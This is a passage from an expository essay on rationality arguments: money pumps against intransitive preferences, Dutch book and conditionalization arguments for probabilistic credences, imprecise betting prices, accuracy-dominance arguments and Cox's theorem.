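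The pump works for longer cycles too. If the agent prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, which they prefer to X₁, the exploiter first asks for a small payment to leave X₁ alone and then offers X₂, X₃ and the rest in turn. The loss can also be large. Suppose the diner would always pay one cent more for the next topping up in the cycle, however much they have already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of offers that ends with C for one cent. The offer before that is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to an opening offer of A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning as before, the diner accepts the opening offer, so they never hear the rest of the series, which has more than a hundred million offers in total.

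### Trusting one's later choices

Before the Upfront pump, Rabinowicz's earlier paper described another pump that works against agents with foresight. In it, the waiter makes exactly three offers and repeats any that the diner refuses. The waiter offers C to a diner holding A, B to a diner holding C, and A− to a diner holding B.

The diner accepts the third offer, whatever it is. If they accepted the first offer, they hold C at the second, where accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so they accept. If they refused the first offer, they still hold A at the second, where accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so they accept again. The choice at the first offer is therefore between A− and B. They accept and end up with A−, having paid for the A they started with.

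This reasoning requires the diner to predict that they would choose rationally even after making a mistake. Suppose the diner expects that, if they accepted the first offer, they would stubbornly refuse the other two and be left with C. Refusing the first offer leads to B, which they prefer to C, so refusing is now the rational choice. A perfectly rational diner could expect this stubbornness, because it would only follow an irrational choice. Dougherty adds that someone who finds they have made two mistakes in a row may reasonably suspect that they are disposed to make more.

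In the Upfront pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use this to prove the result without assuming anything about how the diner behaves after a mistake. They assume only that the diner stays rational, and trusts themselves to be rational, at points that can be reached without a mistake.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose it is rational to refuse the first offer. The diner then reaches the second offer without a mistake and still trusts their own judgement. Suppose it is also rational to refuse the second offer. The diner would then expect to choose rationally at the third and take C. But the diner prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is irrational, and a diner who has reached it rationally must take B. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B instead of A−, which is also irrational and contradicts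 the first supposition.

The same proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. There we would have to show that accepting the first offer leads to A−. Backward induction recommends two more trades after the first, but if accepting the first offer is a mistake, we can't say what the diner would do next.

Dougherty avoids backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and owns a pint of each. The seller offers her strawberry for vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. If Jones accepts all three trades, she ends up with one pint of each flavour, as before, but has lost the fee. If she refuses the first trade and accepts the others, she has two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate, no strawberry and all her money. She prefers the first result, which differs only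 in that she has strawberry instead of the extra vanilla and has paid the fee. For the same reason, she prefers to accept each trade whatever she does about the other two, so she doesn't need to predict her later choices.

Dougherty admits this version covers fewer cases. It needs goods that come in separate units, and it doesn't work against someone whose preferences become transitive once they own two pints. It also fails if accepting one trade would cause Jones to accept the others and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, because that gives her a good reason to refuse. Dougherty thinks we can exclude this last case by assuming that Jones's preferences are stable and that she bases her choices only on them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because a choice might damage her rationality without changing her preferences, and she might then refuse later trades out of perversity.

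### A rule for refusing the first offer

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule, *self-regulation*, that would protect the diner from the Upfront pump. As Gustafsson describes it, the rule forbids any avoidable choice that might lead, through later permissible choices, to a result the agent would not have picked from the full list at the start. The diner would not pick A− from a list that includes A, so under this rule they should refuse the first offer.

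Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that this refusal is irrational. Ahmed answers that self-regulating agents still keep their money. This is true, but it does not defend cyclic preferences, since the question was whether a *rational* agent could have them.

Gustafsson also gives a money pump for agents who follow the rule. We can restate it with a diner who owns a covered dish, equally likely to hold a slice of onion, pineapple or mushroom, and who would pay two pennies for any step up in the cycle. The waiter offers to leave if the diner pays one penny. If the diner refuses, the waiter lifts the lid and offers, for two pennies, to replace the slice with the one the diner prefers to it.

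The diner would always accept the second offer, swapping onion for mushroom, pineapple for onion, or mushroom for pineapple. After the swap, the diner still has an equal chance of each topping but is two pennies poorer. A diner who foresees this pays the one penny. Self-regulation cannot help, because the diner would not have picked either result they can expect. A rule against avoidable choices doesn't apply when both choices have the same fault.

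This version also needs the premise that the diner prefers one gamble to another if both give the same chances of the same toppings and the second always costs more. Even people who dislike risk can accept that.

### When nobody exploits the agent

Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may reasonably think offers like the waiter's are unlikely, and Derek Parfit that cyclic preferences might have good effects as well as bad ones. Both objections would be strong if the argument were a warning about losing money. Gustafsson says that it isn't, and that it doesn't aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful. The waiter's offers are a test case, and the sixth premise extends the verdict from that case to everyday life. Gustafsson defends this premise by denying that there is "rational luck". He holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on which situation they happen to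 be in.

The argument also works if the waiter means well. Dougherty suggests imagining him as a kindly old man who wants everyone to have the ice cream they like and charges a token fee. Jones still ends up with what she started with and less money. Instead of money, she could lose the ten minutes she spends walking back and forth to the counter. The size of the loss doesn't matter, because she could have kept what she had without losing anything.

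A loss does not always reveal a defect in someone's preferences. If a waiter fined customers for having acyclic preferences, they could not avoid the fine, so it would not be evidence about their rationality. In the Upfront pump, however, the diner could keep both the slice and the penny by making three choices that are all open to them, and only their own preferences at each step prevent this.

Some critics deny that the free slice is available in the relevant sense, because at the first offer, the diner cannot make their later self refuse mushroom. Gustafsson accepts that paying the penny is reasonable for someone with these preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because the cycle is the only reason the diner cannot rely on their later self.

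Brian Hedden compares the diner's earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't conclude that either player is irrational, so he sees no reason to blame the diner. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises because the two players want different things. The diner has the same preferences at every offer and always knows what they have already chosen, so their earlier and later selves should have no trouble coordinating.

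It is harder to say whether choosing a dominated option is a sign of irrationality when no one profits from the choice. John Cantwell describes a case that we can picture as a restaurant with three tables. The first offers A− or B, the second B− or C, and the third C− or A, where B− and C− are pineapple and mushroom with a penny less. The diner takes A− at the first table, B− at the second, and C− at the third. Wherever they sit, they pay a penny for a slice they could have had for free at another table: A at the third, B at the first, and C at the second.

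Gustafsson doesn't count this as a money pump, because a diner who arrives with A and leaves with C− has a slice they prefer to the one they brought, and the restaurant gave up a mushroom slice to earn its penny. He also doesn't treat every dominated choice as a sign of irrationality, because of cases with infinitely many offers. Suppose someone offers you a little more money each time, and you can leave with your winnings whenever you like, but if you accept every offer you must return everything and pay a fee. Whenever you stop, you would have done better to stop one offer later. So every plan is dominated, even though there is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less.

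But nobody could find a best stopping point in an endless list, whereas anyone with acyclic preferences over the toppings could find a best table. Cantwell's case therefore seems to count against cyclic preferences, even though it is doubtful that the restaurant would profit.

The sixth premise remains the easiest to reject. Someone could accept every step of the pump and still hold that preferences are irrational only if they serve their owner badly in situations that actually arise. On that view, the pump shows only a vulnerability. Rabinowicz himself questions in *Money Pump with Foresight* whether we must treat exploitability as proof of irrationality, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave the question open.

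### From cycles to other failures of transitivity

The pumps so far apply only to cycles of strict preference, but transitivity can fail in other ways. Suppose a second coffee drinker cares about taste but not about their sugar intake. This drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. The Upfront pump does not work here, because if the drinker starts with three lumps and the last offer is two, they are indifferent and need not accept.

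Gustafsson turns such preferences into a strict cycle in two ways. One is to add small costs. Suppose three lumps cost two cents, two lumps cost one cent, and one lump is free. The drinker prefers three lumps to one, because they can taste the difference and think it worth two cents. They prefer one lump to two, because the cups taste the same and one lump is cheaper. They prefer two lumps to three for the same reason. These preferences form a strict cycle, and the Upfront pump applies.

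The extra premise is that a small cost always breaks a tie. This is a special case of transitivity, so anyone who doubts transitivity may doubt the premise too. For instance, someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson answers that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and that a variant of his pump against gaps applies to it.

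The other way, which Gustafsson first published in 2010, uses bets. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and the colour determines how much sugar the drinker gets:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Bet 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Bet 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 if the wheel stops on red, Bet 2 is better than Bet 3 if it stops on green, and Bet 3 is better than Bet 1 if it stops on blue. In each comparison, the two bets are equally good otherwise. Suppose the drinker accepts a *dominance* principle, preferring one bet to another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some event with positive probability. Their preferences among the bets then form a strict cycle. Unlike the premise about small costs, this principle does not conflict with the usual examples of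 intransitive preference, so it is a fairer starting point.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the principle but finds two limits to its use. The milder one is that the agent may give one of the events zero probability. If the drinker is sure the wheel will not stop on red, they no longer strictly prefer Bet 1 to Bet 2, and the strict cycle disappears. The person running the wheel can announce that all three colours are equally likely, but the drinker doesn't have to believe it. This problem is minor because the argument can use any three events that the agent considers possible.

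Mongin's other objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event occurs. His example is a rock climber choosing among Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres) for a climb in a year's time. The climber will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent condition and equally dreadful if he is in mediocre condition. If he is in fair condition, he will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso but be indifferent between any two peaks closer in height. Bets that depend on his condition therefore produce only one strict preference, which is not enough for a cycle because a cycle needs three.

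Mongin replies that using the coloured wheel here too would not remove the climber's uncertainty about his condition. It would give nine possible states, one for each pair of a colour and a condition, and "red" would cover three states in which the climber has different preferences. Mongin therefore thinks the climber has no definite preferences given only a colour, and concludes that the extended argument is valid but doesn't apply to everyone.

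This seems too pessimistic in at least one case. If the climber ranked the peaks while unsure of his condition, learning that a wheel has stopped on red gives him no reason to change that ranking, and the bets produce a cycle as before. Mongin's objection is stronger if the climber assumed he would be in fair condition when he formed his original preferences.

Neither method covers an agent who prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Gustafsson excludes this case by assuming completeness, so his argument for full transitivity depends on his separate argument against gaps.

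## Consistent beliefs: sure losses and accuracy

The money pump does not work against a diner who ranks the toppings without a cycle but has credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.7 in tails. To show that credences should obey the probability axioms, we need to find a fault in the numbers themselves. The oldest argument treats them as prices and finds bets that lose money, while a newer one measures how far they are from the truth. (Savage derived probabilities from preferences instead, and Wald's theorem, the subject of the next section, derives them from undominated policies.)

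### The Dutch book theorem

A ticket on heads pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Suppose the diner will buy or sell this ticket at a price in dollars equal to their credence in heads, and likewise for tails. The diner then pays $1.30 for one ticket on each side of the coin. Exactly one ticket wins, so the diner gets $1 back and loses 30 cents however the coin lands. If the credences were 0.3 and 0.4, a bookmaker would buy both tickets from the diner for 70 cents and collect $1. The diner avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1.

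The probability axioms, in their simplest form, are:

1. No credence is negative.
2. A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a credence of 1.
3. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

By the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's prices violate any of these axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices that loses the agent money whatever happens. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, proves this one axiom at a time. An agent who prices a ticket at minus 10 cents will pay someone 10 cents to take it, and may then owe that person a dollar as well. An agent who prices a sure winner at 90 cents will sell it for 90 cents and have to pay out $1. An agent who prices the same ticket at $1.10 will buy it for $1.10 and lose 10 cents.

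For the third axiom, take a wheel that stops on red, blue or green. The agent's prices are 30 cents for red, 30 cents for blue, and 70 cents for "red or blue". The bookmaker sells the agent the combined ticket for 70 cents and buys the two separate tickets from the agent for a total of 60 cents. If the wheel stops on red or blue, each side owes the other $1, and if it stops on green, neither owes anything. The agent loses 10 cents either way. If the combined ticket were cheaper than the two separate tickets together, the bookmaker would reverse all the trades.

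A similar rule covers propositions that can both be true. Tickets on A and on B together always pay as much as tickets on "both" and on "at least one": $2 if both propositions are true, $1 if only one is, and nothing otherwise. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) proves that a Dutch book exists if and only if the two pairs have different total prices, provided each price lies between 0 and 1 and no ticket costs more than another that wins whenever the first does.

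As Hájek points out, none of this is yet a reason to obey the axioms, because agents who obey them might face sure losses too. The argument also needs the *converse* Dutch book theorem, which says that if prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices is sure to lose. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved it independently in 1955. Each bet's gains and losses average to zero when weighted by the agent's probabilities, so the combined result of several bets also averages to zero. That would be impossible if every possible result were a loss. Bookmakers were already concerned with avoiding books that lose whatever happens, and Lehman credits them with the name "dutch book" in *On confirmation and rational betting*.

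The converse depends on what counts as a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of "nothing is both red and green all over", a necessary truth but not a truth of logic. Someone can obey the three axioms above, bet against this claim, and be certain to lose. We can exclude such cases by strengthening the second axiom to cover all necessary truths, or by narrowing the definition of a sure loss.

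### Conditional probability

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky uses the same method to derive a rule for conditional probability. We can restate his example with the weather and a train. The agent offers three tickets:

- A rain ticket costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains.
- A conditional ticket costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the train is late, but the seller refunds the price if it does not rain.
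- A joint ticket costs 20 cents and pays $1 if it rains and the train is late.

A bookmaker sells the agent ten of each of the first two tickets and buys ten joint tickets. The bookmaker's profit, in dollars, is:

| | No rain | Rain, train on time | Rain, train late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells ten rain tickets | +6 | −4 | −4 |
| Sells ten conditional tickets | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Buys ten joint tickets | −2 | −2 | +8 |
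| Total | +4 | +1 | +1 |

We can find the price that would have been safe for a joint ticket by building one from the other two tickets. We buy 0.7 of a rain ticket, which costs 42 cents, and one conditional ticket. If it stays dry, the seller refunds the conditional ticket and we lose 42 cents. If it rains, the part-ticket pays 70 cents, which covers the price of the conditional ticket, and we get $1 if the train is late. The combination therefore costs 42 cents and pays exactly what a joint ticket pays.

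An agent who trades joint tickets at any other price is buying and selling the same thing at two prices. A bookmaker who sells the agent seven rain tickets and ten conditional tickets, and buys ten joint tickets, makes $2.20 in all three cases. The safe price is the product of the other two, so the rule is

P(rain and late) = P(rain) × P(late, given rain).

### Learning from evidence

The conditional ticket has a price today, before anyone knows whether it will rain. A further question is how confident the agent should be in a late train after learning that it is raining. The usual answer is *conditionalization*, the rule that after learning E and nothing more, the agent's new credence in any proposition should equal the old credence in it given E. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.7 in a late train given rain, then on learning that it is raining, the agent's credence in a late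 train should become 0.7.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents who plan to do anything else. Suppose the agent plans to move to 0.5. Before the weather is known, the bookmaker sells the agent three bets, each at a fair price by the agent's own credences:

| Bet | Price | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 cents | $1 if it rains and the train is late |
| 2 | 28 cents | 70 cents if it stays dry |
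| 3 | 12 cents | 20 cents if it rains |

The agent has paid 82 cents. If it stays dry, the agent gets 70 cents back and loses 12. If it rains, the agent gets 20 cents from the third bet and sells the bookmaker a ticket on a late train at the new price of 50 cents. If the train is late, the agent collects $1 on the first bet and pays it out on this ticket. The agent has therefore received 70 cents in total and again loses 12.

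Together, the first two bets amount to buying a conditional ticket for 70 cents. If it rains, the agent sells it back for 50. The third bet spreads this 20-cent loss so that the agent loses money whether or not it rains. If the agent planned to move to a probability above 0.7, the bookmaker would take the other side of every bet.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much an agent can be made to lose through such trades. For a yes-or-no question, let D be the gap between the agent's current credence and the average credence it will have after learning, with each possible piece of evidence weighted by how likely the agent now thinks it is. The largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth. An agent whose credence is 0.5 now but will be 0.6 on average can be made to lose one-eleventh of its wealth.

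Lewis's argument assumes that the agent has a fixed plan, because the bookmaker must place the first three bets before it rains and has to know by then whether the agent's later credence will be too low or too high. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that no strategy is therefore guaranteed to work against an agent who has no plan. Hájek notes that a bookmaker could still make the right bets by accident. But anyone who buys a pizza, changes their mind about its value and sells it for less also loses money, and we would not usually call that irrational, so the argument is more convincing when it is directed at the plan.

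J. Dmitri Gallow has shown that even agents who conditionalize can lose if the things they might learn overlap. Suppose someone rolls a die and will truthfully announce either "at most four" or "at least three". The agent's credence in "three or four" is ⅓ now and will be ½ after conditionalizing on either statement. A bookmaker can pay the agent 33 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the roll is three or four, then sell it back for 50 cents after the announcement. The agent can avoid this loss by conditionalizing on the fact that the speaker *said* "at most four", which also takes account of how the speaker chose what to say. The possible announcements do not overlap, although their contents do.

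The ordinary rule also fails when the evidence had a credence of zero, because the rule divides by that credence. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, each exact point has a probability of zero, yet the dart will land on one of them. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla proves both theorems for a more general rule that covers many such cases.

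A bigger worry is that similar bets guarantee a loss for people who seem sensible. In 1984, van Fraassen constructed such bets against anyone who violates the *Reflection* principle. Reflection requires that if you suppose your future credence in something will be r, your present credence in it, under that supposition, is also r. William Talbott's counterexample is a person who ate spaghetti last night and is nearly certain of it. In a year they will have forgotten, and since they eat spaghetti one night in ten, their credence will be about 0.1. It would be absurd for them to doubt now that they ate spaghetti because they expect to forget it.

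David Christensen compares a person's credences at different times with those of a husband and wife. A bookmaker could exploit the difference between the couple's credences even if neither spouse is irrational. This comparison also weakens the case for conditionalization, though less so if the agent has adopted a rival rule in advance, because the agent then holds the present credences and the plan at the same time. The Dutch book entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise concludes that Lewis's argument supports only a rule against committing in advance to an alternative to conditionalization, under certain further conditions.

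### From credences to prices

The bets on the coin all happen at once, so they avoid these problems. But the argument still depends on the diner's credences fixing the diner's prices, and they may not. For example, someone who needs $1 for the bus home may accept terrible odds for a chance of getting it. Conditional bets add another complication. In Hájek's example, you may think it unlikely that you would know the CIA was spying on you, given that it was. But a conditional bet on your knowing is still attractive, because by the time you learn that its condition has been met, you know about the spying.

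Brian Hedden has identified a further assumption in the way the argument calculates fair prices. If the heads ticket costs x dollars, the diner gains 1 − x on heads and loses x on tails. The standard calculation weights the loss by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which makes 60 cents the fair price. But the diner's credence in tails is 0.7. If we use that number instead, the bet is fair when

0.6 × (1 − x) = 0.7 × x,

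so x is 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 46 cents. By the same method, the tails ticket is worth 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or about 54 cents. The two prices add up to exactly $1, so there is no Dutch book. The standard calculation assumes that a person's credence in "not heads" is 1 minus their credence in heads, which is part of what the argument was supposed to prove.

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which uses apples, has the same gap. He offers to swap a diner's apple for a gamble that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails. With weights of 0.6 on heads and 0.7 on tails, the diner values the gamble at 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04 apples, makes the swap, and is sure to lose 0.2 apples. But keeping the apple also means having one apple on heads and one on tails. If the diner values that the same way, it is worth 1.3 apples, and the diner keeps the apple.

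This diner bets exactly like someone with credences of about 0.46 and 0.54, so we can view the diner as having those probabilities. But the theorem shows only that prices must obey the axioms to avoid a sure loss. We need a further argument to conclude that the credences behind those prices must obey them too.

### Taking the bets together

The person must also be willing to accept the losing pair of tickets together. Hájek calls the general assumption, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of the values of the bets in it, the *package principle*. The argument for the additivity axiom needs this principle, but the arguments for the first two axioms don't, because a single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for someone who violates either of them. The principle can fail. For example, a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might be willing to spend $2 on either of two bets but refuse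 to take both and risk walking home.

We could avoid this problem by paying out in units of utility instead of dollars. But the usual way of defining those units is through a representation theorem, which already gives the agent probabilities and so makes the Dutch book unnecessary. Bets can also affect each other in ways that have nothing to do with money. Hájek imagines that he is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but he knows she hates him betting on politics, so once he has bet on Labour, he is less confident about her mood.

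The principle is least plausible for infinite sets. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat any finite number of them without penalty, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, yet taking them all is a disaster. This is a serious difficulty for extending the additivity axiom to infinitely many propositions, because that extension relies on an infinite set of bets, whereas the coin example needs only two.

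### What is wrong with a sure loss?

As with the money pump, the diner may never meet anyone who would exploit them, and they can also refuse to bet. A bookmaker might also buy both tickets from the diner for $1.30, and the diner would then pay out $1 on the winning ticket and keep 30 cents however the coin landed. Hájek has answered this last point by supposing that agents accept any bet they consider fair *or better*. Agents who obey the axioms can then have a sure gain too, for instance by buying both tickets for 90 cents, but only agents who violate the axioms can be led into a sure loss.

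Even as an argument about protecting one's savings, the Dutch book would be weak, because a small sure loss may be better than a risk of a large one. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) groups the Dutch book with the money pump as arguments that judge an attitude by the choices it leads to, and argues that both fail. Many defenders of the Dutch book therefore prefer a reading that goes back to Ramsey, in which the loss only reveals an inconsistency. In the wheel example, the agent values a ticket on "red or blue" at 70 cents, but values the separate tickets on red and on blue at 60 cents together. The agent values the same payments differently depending on their description.

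This reading fits additivity well if we accept the package principle, but it fits the second axiom less naturally. Someone who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be less than certain of it without evaluating anything twice, and may even be responding sensibly to their evidence.

Christensen also doubts that betting can reveal what is wrong with a belief. If the "Bayesian Thought Police" tortured everyone who violated the probability axioms, it would be prudent to obey the axioms, but this would not show that credences violating them were unreasonable *as beliefs*.

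### Different prices for buying and selling

Real bookmakers buy at lower prices than they sell, because they need a margin and, Yudkowsky adds, because a customer who is keen to trade may know something they don't. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a coin lands on the side it names, and an agent will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on either side and sell one for no less than 60. Anyone who sells the agent both tickets receives at most 80 cents and must pay out $1, while anyone who buys both pays at least $1.20 and gets $1 back. The agent therefore cannot suffer a sure loss, but its prices are equally consistent with every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6.

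The statistician Peter Walley, who developed a general theory of such prices, distinguished two kinds of consistency. An agent *avoids sure loss* if no finite combination of the bets it accepts loses whatever happens. An agent is *coherent*, in Walley's sense, if it also has no buying price lower than its other buying prices imply.

Suppose an agent will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket on red, 30 cents for one on blue, but only 50 cents for "red or blue". This agent avoids sure loss, because its prices would all be acceptable to someone whose probabilities were 0.3 for red, 0.3 for blue and 0.4 for green. But the agent is not coherent, because it will pay 60 cents for the two separate tickets, which together pay exactly as much as the combined one. If someone offers the combined ticket for 55 cents and the separate ones for 30 cents each, the agent may refuse the combined ticket, buy the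 separate ones, and pay 5 cents more for the same prospects. An incoherent agent can therefore overpay even when it avoids sure loss. This agent can become coherent by raising its price for "red or blue" to 60 cents.

The agent who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 is coherent in this sense, so coherence does not require probabilities. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) proves that coherent buying prices form a probability distribution only if they match the selling prices. *What is the plausibility of probability?* (2015) reports that the standard version of Dempster–Shafer theory, in which a proposition has a lower and an upper degree of support, also counts as coherent if we drop the assumption that any two degrees of belief can be ranked.

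Elga argues that agents with a range of prices are irrational for a different reason. Suppose someone offers our agent a ticket on heads for 45 cents, and then a ticket on tails for 45 cents. Accepting both would bring a sure profit of 10 cents, but given its range of prices, the agent may refuse both. An agent who knows that both offers are coming can buy both tickets and take the profit, but Elga doubts that any satisfactory rule would always require this. The dispute resembles the one about preferential gaps, since between 40 and 60 cents the agent has no settled preference between the ticket and the money. Missing a sure profit is also less serious than suffering a sure loss.

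### The accuracy argument

The same credences of 0.6 and 0.7 have a fault that has nothing to do with money. If the coin lands heads, the perfectly accurate credences are 1 in heads and 0 in tails. The *Brier penalty*, named after a meteorologist who used it to score weather forecasts, is the sum of the squared distances from these ideal values. We can compare the diner's credences with 0.45 in heads and 0.55 in tails:

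| Credences in heads and tails | Penalty if heads | Penalty if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 | 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 |

The second pair is more accurate however the coin lands, so it dominates the first. The diner can work this out without knowing anything about the coin.

A graph shows why this happens, with the credence in heads on one axis and the credence in tails on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that obey the probability axioms form the straight line between them. The diner's point, (0.6, 0.7), lies off this line, and the nearest point on it is (0.45, 0.55). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to the nearest point on the line reduces the squared distance to both ends by the same amount, here 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

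Someone already on the line cannot improve in this way. Moving along the line brings them closer to one truth and further from the other, and moving off it cannot bring them closer to both. With more propositions, the line becomes a higher-dimensional shape with flat sides, but the same reasoning applies.

De Finetti had already used a squared penalty to derive the probability axioms. In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce turned the idea into an argument about belief alone. He held that the aim of credences is accuracy, and showed that credences which violate the axioms are dominated on every measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions. His argument answers Christensen's complaint, because inaccuracy is plainly a fault in a belief. It also doesn't require the diner to bet, accept packages or have a single price.

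### Which measures of accuracy count?

The result depends on the measure of inaccuracy. Patrick Maher objected that Joyce's conditions exclude an obvious one, which adds up the distances from the truth without squaring them. On this measure, the diner's penalty is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 on heads and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 on tails. The pair (0.45, 0.55) has the same penalties. The heads and tails penalties add up to 2 for every pair of credences between 0 and 1, so no pair can have a lower penalty than another in both cases.

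Plain distance has odd consequences, though. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads expects a penalty of 0.48 from that credence, but only 0.4 from a credence of 1. They would therefore expect to become more accurate by becoming certain of heads, with no new evidence. The the consequences are worse for a wheel that is equally likely to stop on red, blue or green. Credences of ⅓ in each colour have a total penalty of ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 4/3 wherever the wheel stops. Someone who gave every colour a credence of zero would have a penalty of only 1, although they know that the wheel must stop on one of them.

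Measures that avoid this problem are called *strictly proper*. On such a measure, anyone whose credences are probabilities expects those credences to be more accurate than any alternative. The Brier penalty is strictly proper, and so are many others. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the accuracy argument works for every strictly proper measure that is continuous and adds up a separate penalty for each proposition. On these measures, credences that violate the axioms are always dominated by credences that obey them, and credences that obey them are never dominated.

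The dispute is therefore now about the reasons for requiring strict propriety. Joyce later argued that any set of probabilities could be the right response to some evidence, such as knowledge of the objective chances, so a measure of accuracy should not rule it out in advance. Critics reply that this favours probabilities without justification, since someone who thought that credences of 0.6 and 0.7 could be the right response to some evidence would want the same protection for them. Joyce's assumption is still weaker than his conclusion. He assumes only that probabilistic credences are sometimes permissible, and people who doubt that they are *required* can often accept this.

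Aaron Bronfman raised a different problem, which arises if several measures of accuracy are legitimate. Consider two variants of the Brier penalty, both strictly proper. One counts errors about tails nine times as heavily as errors about heads, and the other does the reverse. The pair (0.33, 0.67) dominates the diner's credences on the first variant, and (0.57, 0.43) dominates them on the second, but no pair dominates them on both. So the diner learns that some pair is better on each measure, but not which pair to adopt. One could avoid this problem by defending a single measure, as Pettigrew has done for the Brier penalty, though that requires a stronger claim about what accuracy is.

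Evidence can also conflict with the recommended improvements. If the diner knows that the coin is biased and has a 0.6 chance of landing heads, the obvious correction is to keep 0.6 for heads and lower tails to 0.4. This pair does not dominate the original on the Brier measure, because its penalty if the coin lands tails is 0.72, compared with 0.45 for the original. Every pair that does dominate the original changes the credence in heads, which the diner had right. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised this worry in 2012. It seems to count against treating the dominating credences as advice. But the diner's credences can still be defective even if the best way to repair them is to look at the evidence.

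### Cox's theorem

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox took a route to probability that uses neither bets nor accuracy. He started with degrees of *plausibility*, which need not behave like probabilities, and made three main assumptions:

- The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number.
- The plausibility of "rain and a late train" depends only on the plausibility of rain and the plausibility of a late train given rain.
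- The plausibility of "no rain" depends only on the plausibility of rain.

He also assumed that the functions are smooth and behave sensibly, so that, for example, "no rain" becomes less plausible as rain becomes more plausible.

Let F be the function that gives the plausibility of "A and B" from the two numbers it depends on. We can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by combining A with B first, or B with C first, and the answer must be the same. F must therefore satisfy the equation

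F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Multiplication satisfies this equation, and every other continuous, strictly increasing solution F is multiplication on a different scale. On the right scale, the plausibilities therefore obey the multiplication rule for conditional probability. The assumption about "not" then lets us adjust the scale so that the numbers for a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

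Surprisingly, this means that the diner's plausibilities can be consistent with Cox's theorem. Suppose they are 0.6 for heads and 0.7 for tails, and the diner multiplies plausibilities to get the plausibility of "and". If we raise every plausibility to a power of about 1.6, multiplication still works, and heads and tails become about 0.44 and 0.56, which sum to 1. As long as the diner's other plausibilities fit the same scale, the original numbers are just rescaled probabilities, which Cox's theorem allows.

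The proof has a gap when there are only finitely many propositions. It needs the equation for F to hold for all numbers x, y and z, but comparing two ways of combining A, B and C shows this only for numbers that are the plausibilities of actual propositions. In 1999, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern used this gap to build a counterexample with twelve possible worlds. Its plausibilities satisfy Cox's stated assumptions, but no change of scale turns them into probabilities.

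One repair, due to the mathematician Jeff Paris, is to assume that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every combination of values. This requires infinitely many possible worlds, much as Savage's theorem required infinitely many states. Another is to assume that the agent could always add new propositions, such as the results of further coin tosses, without changing the existing plausibilities. *What is the plausibility of probability?* explains that both repairs are meant to establish that the combining rules obey the same algebraic laws as multiplication and addition. The second is easier to accept for an agent with a limited set of beliefs, because it requires only that those beliefs could be extended.

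Cox's theorem doesn't imply that an agent who violates its assumptions loses anything. The agent who buys tickets at 40 cents and sells them at 60 violates the first assumption, because no single number expresses how plausible that agent finds heads. Someone who thinks this agent is irrational needs a separate argument that plausibility must be a single number.

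## Undominated policies and the complete class theorem

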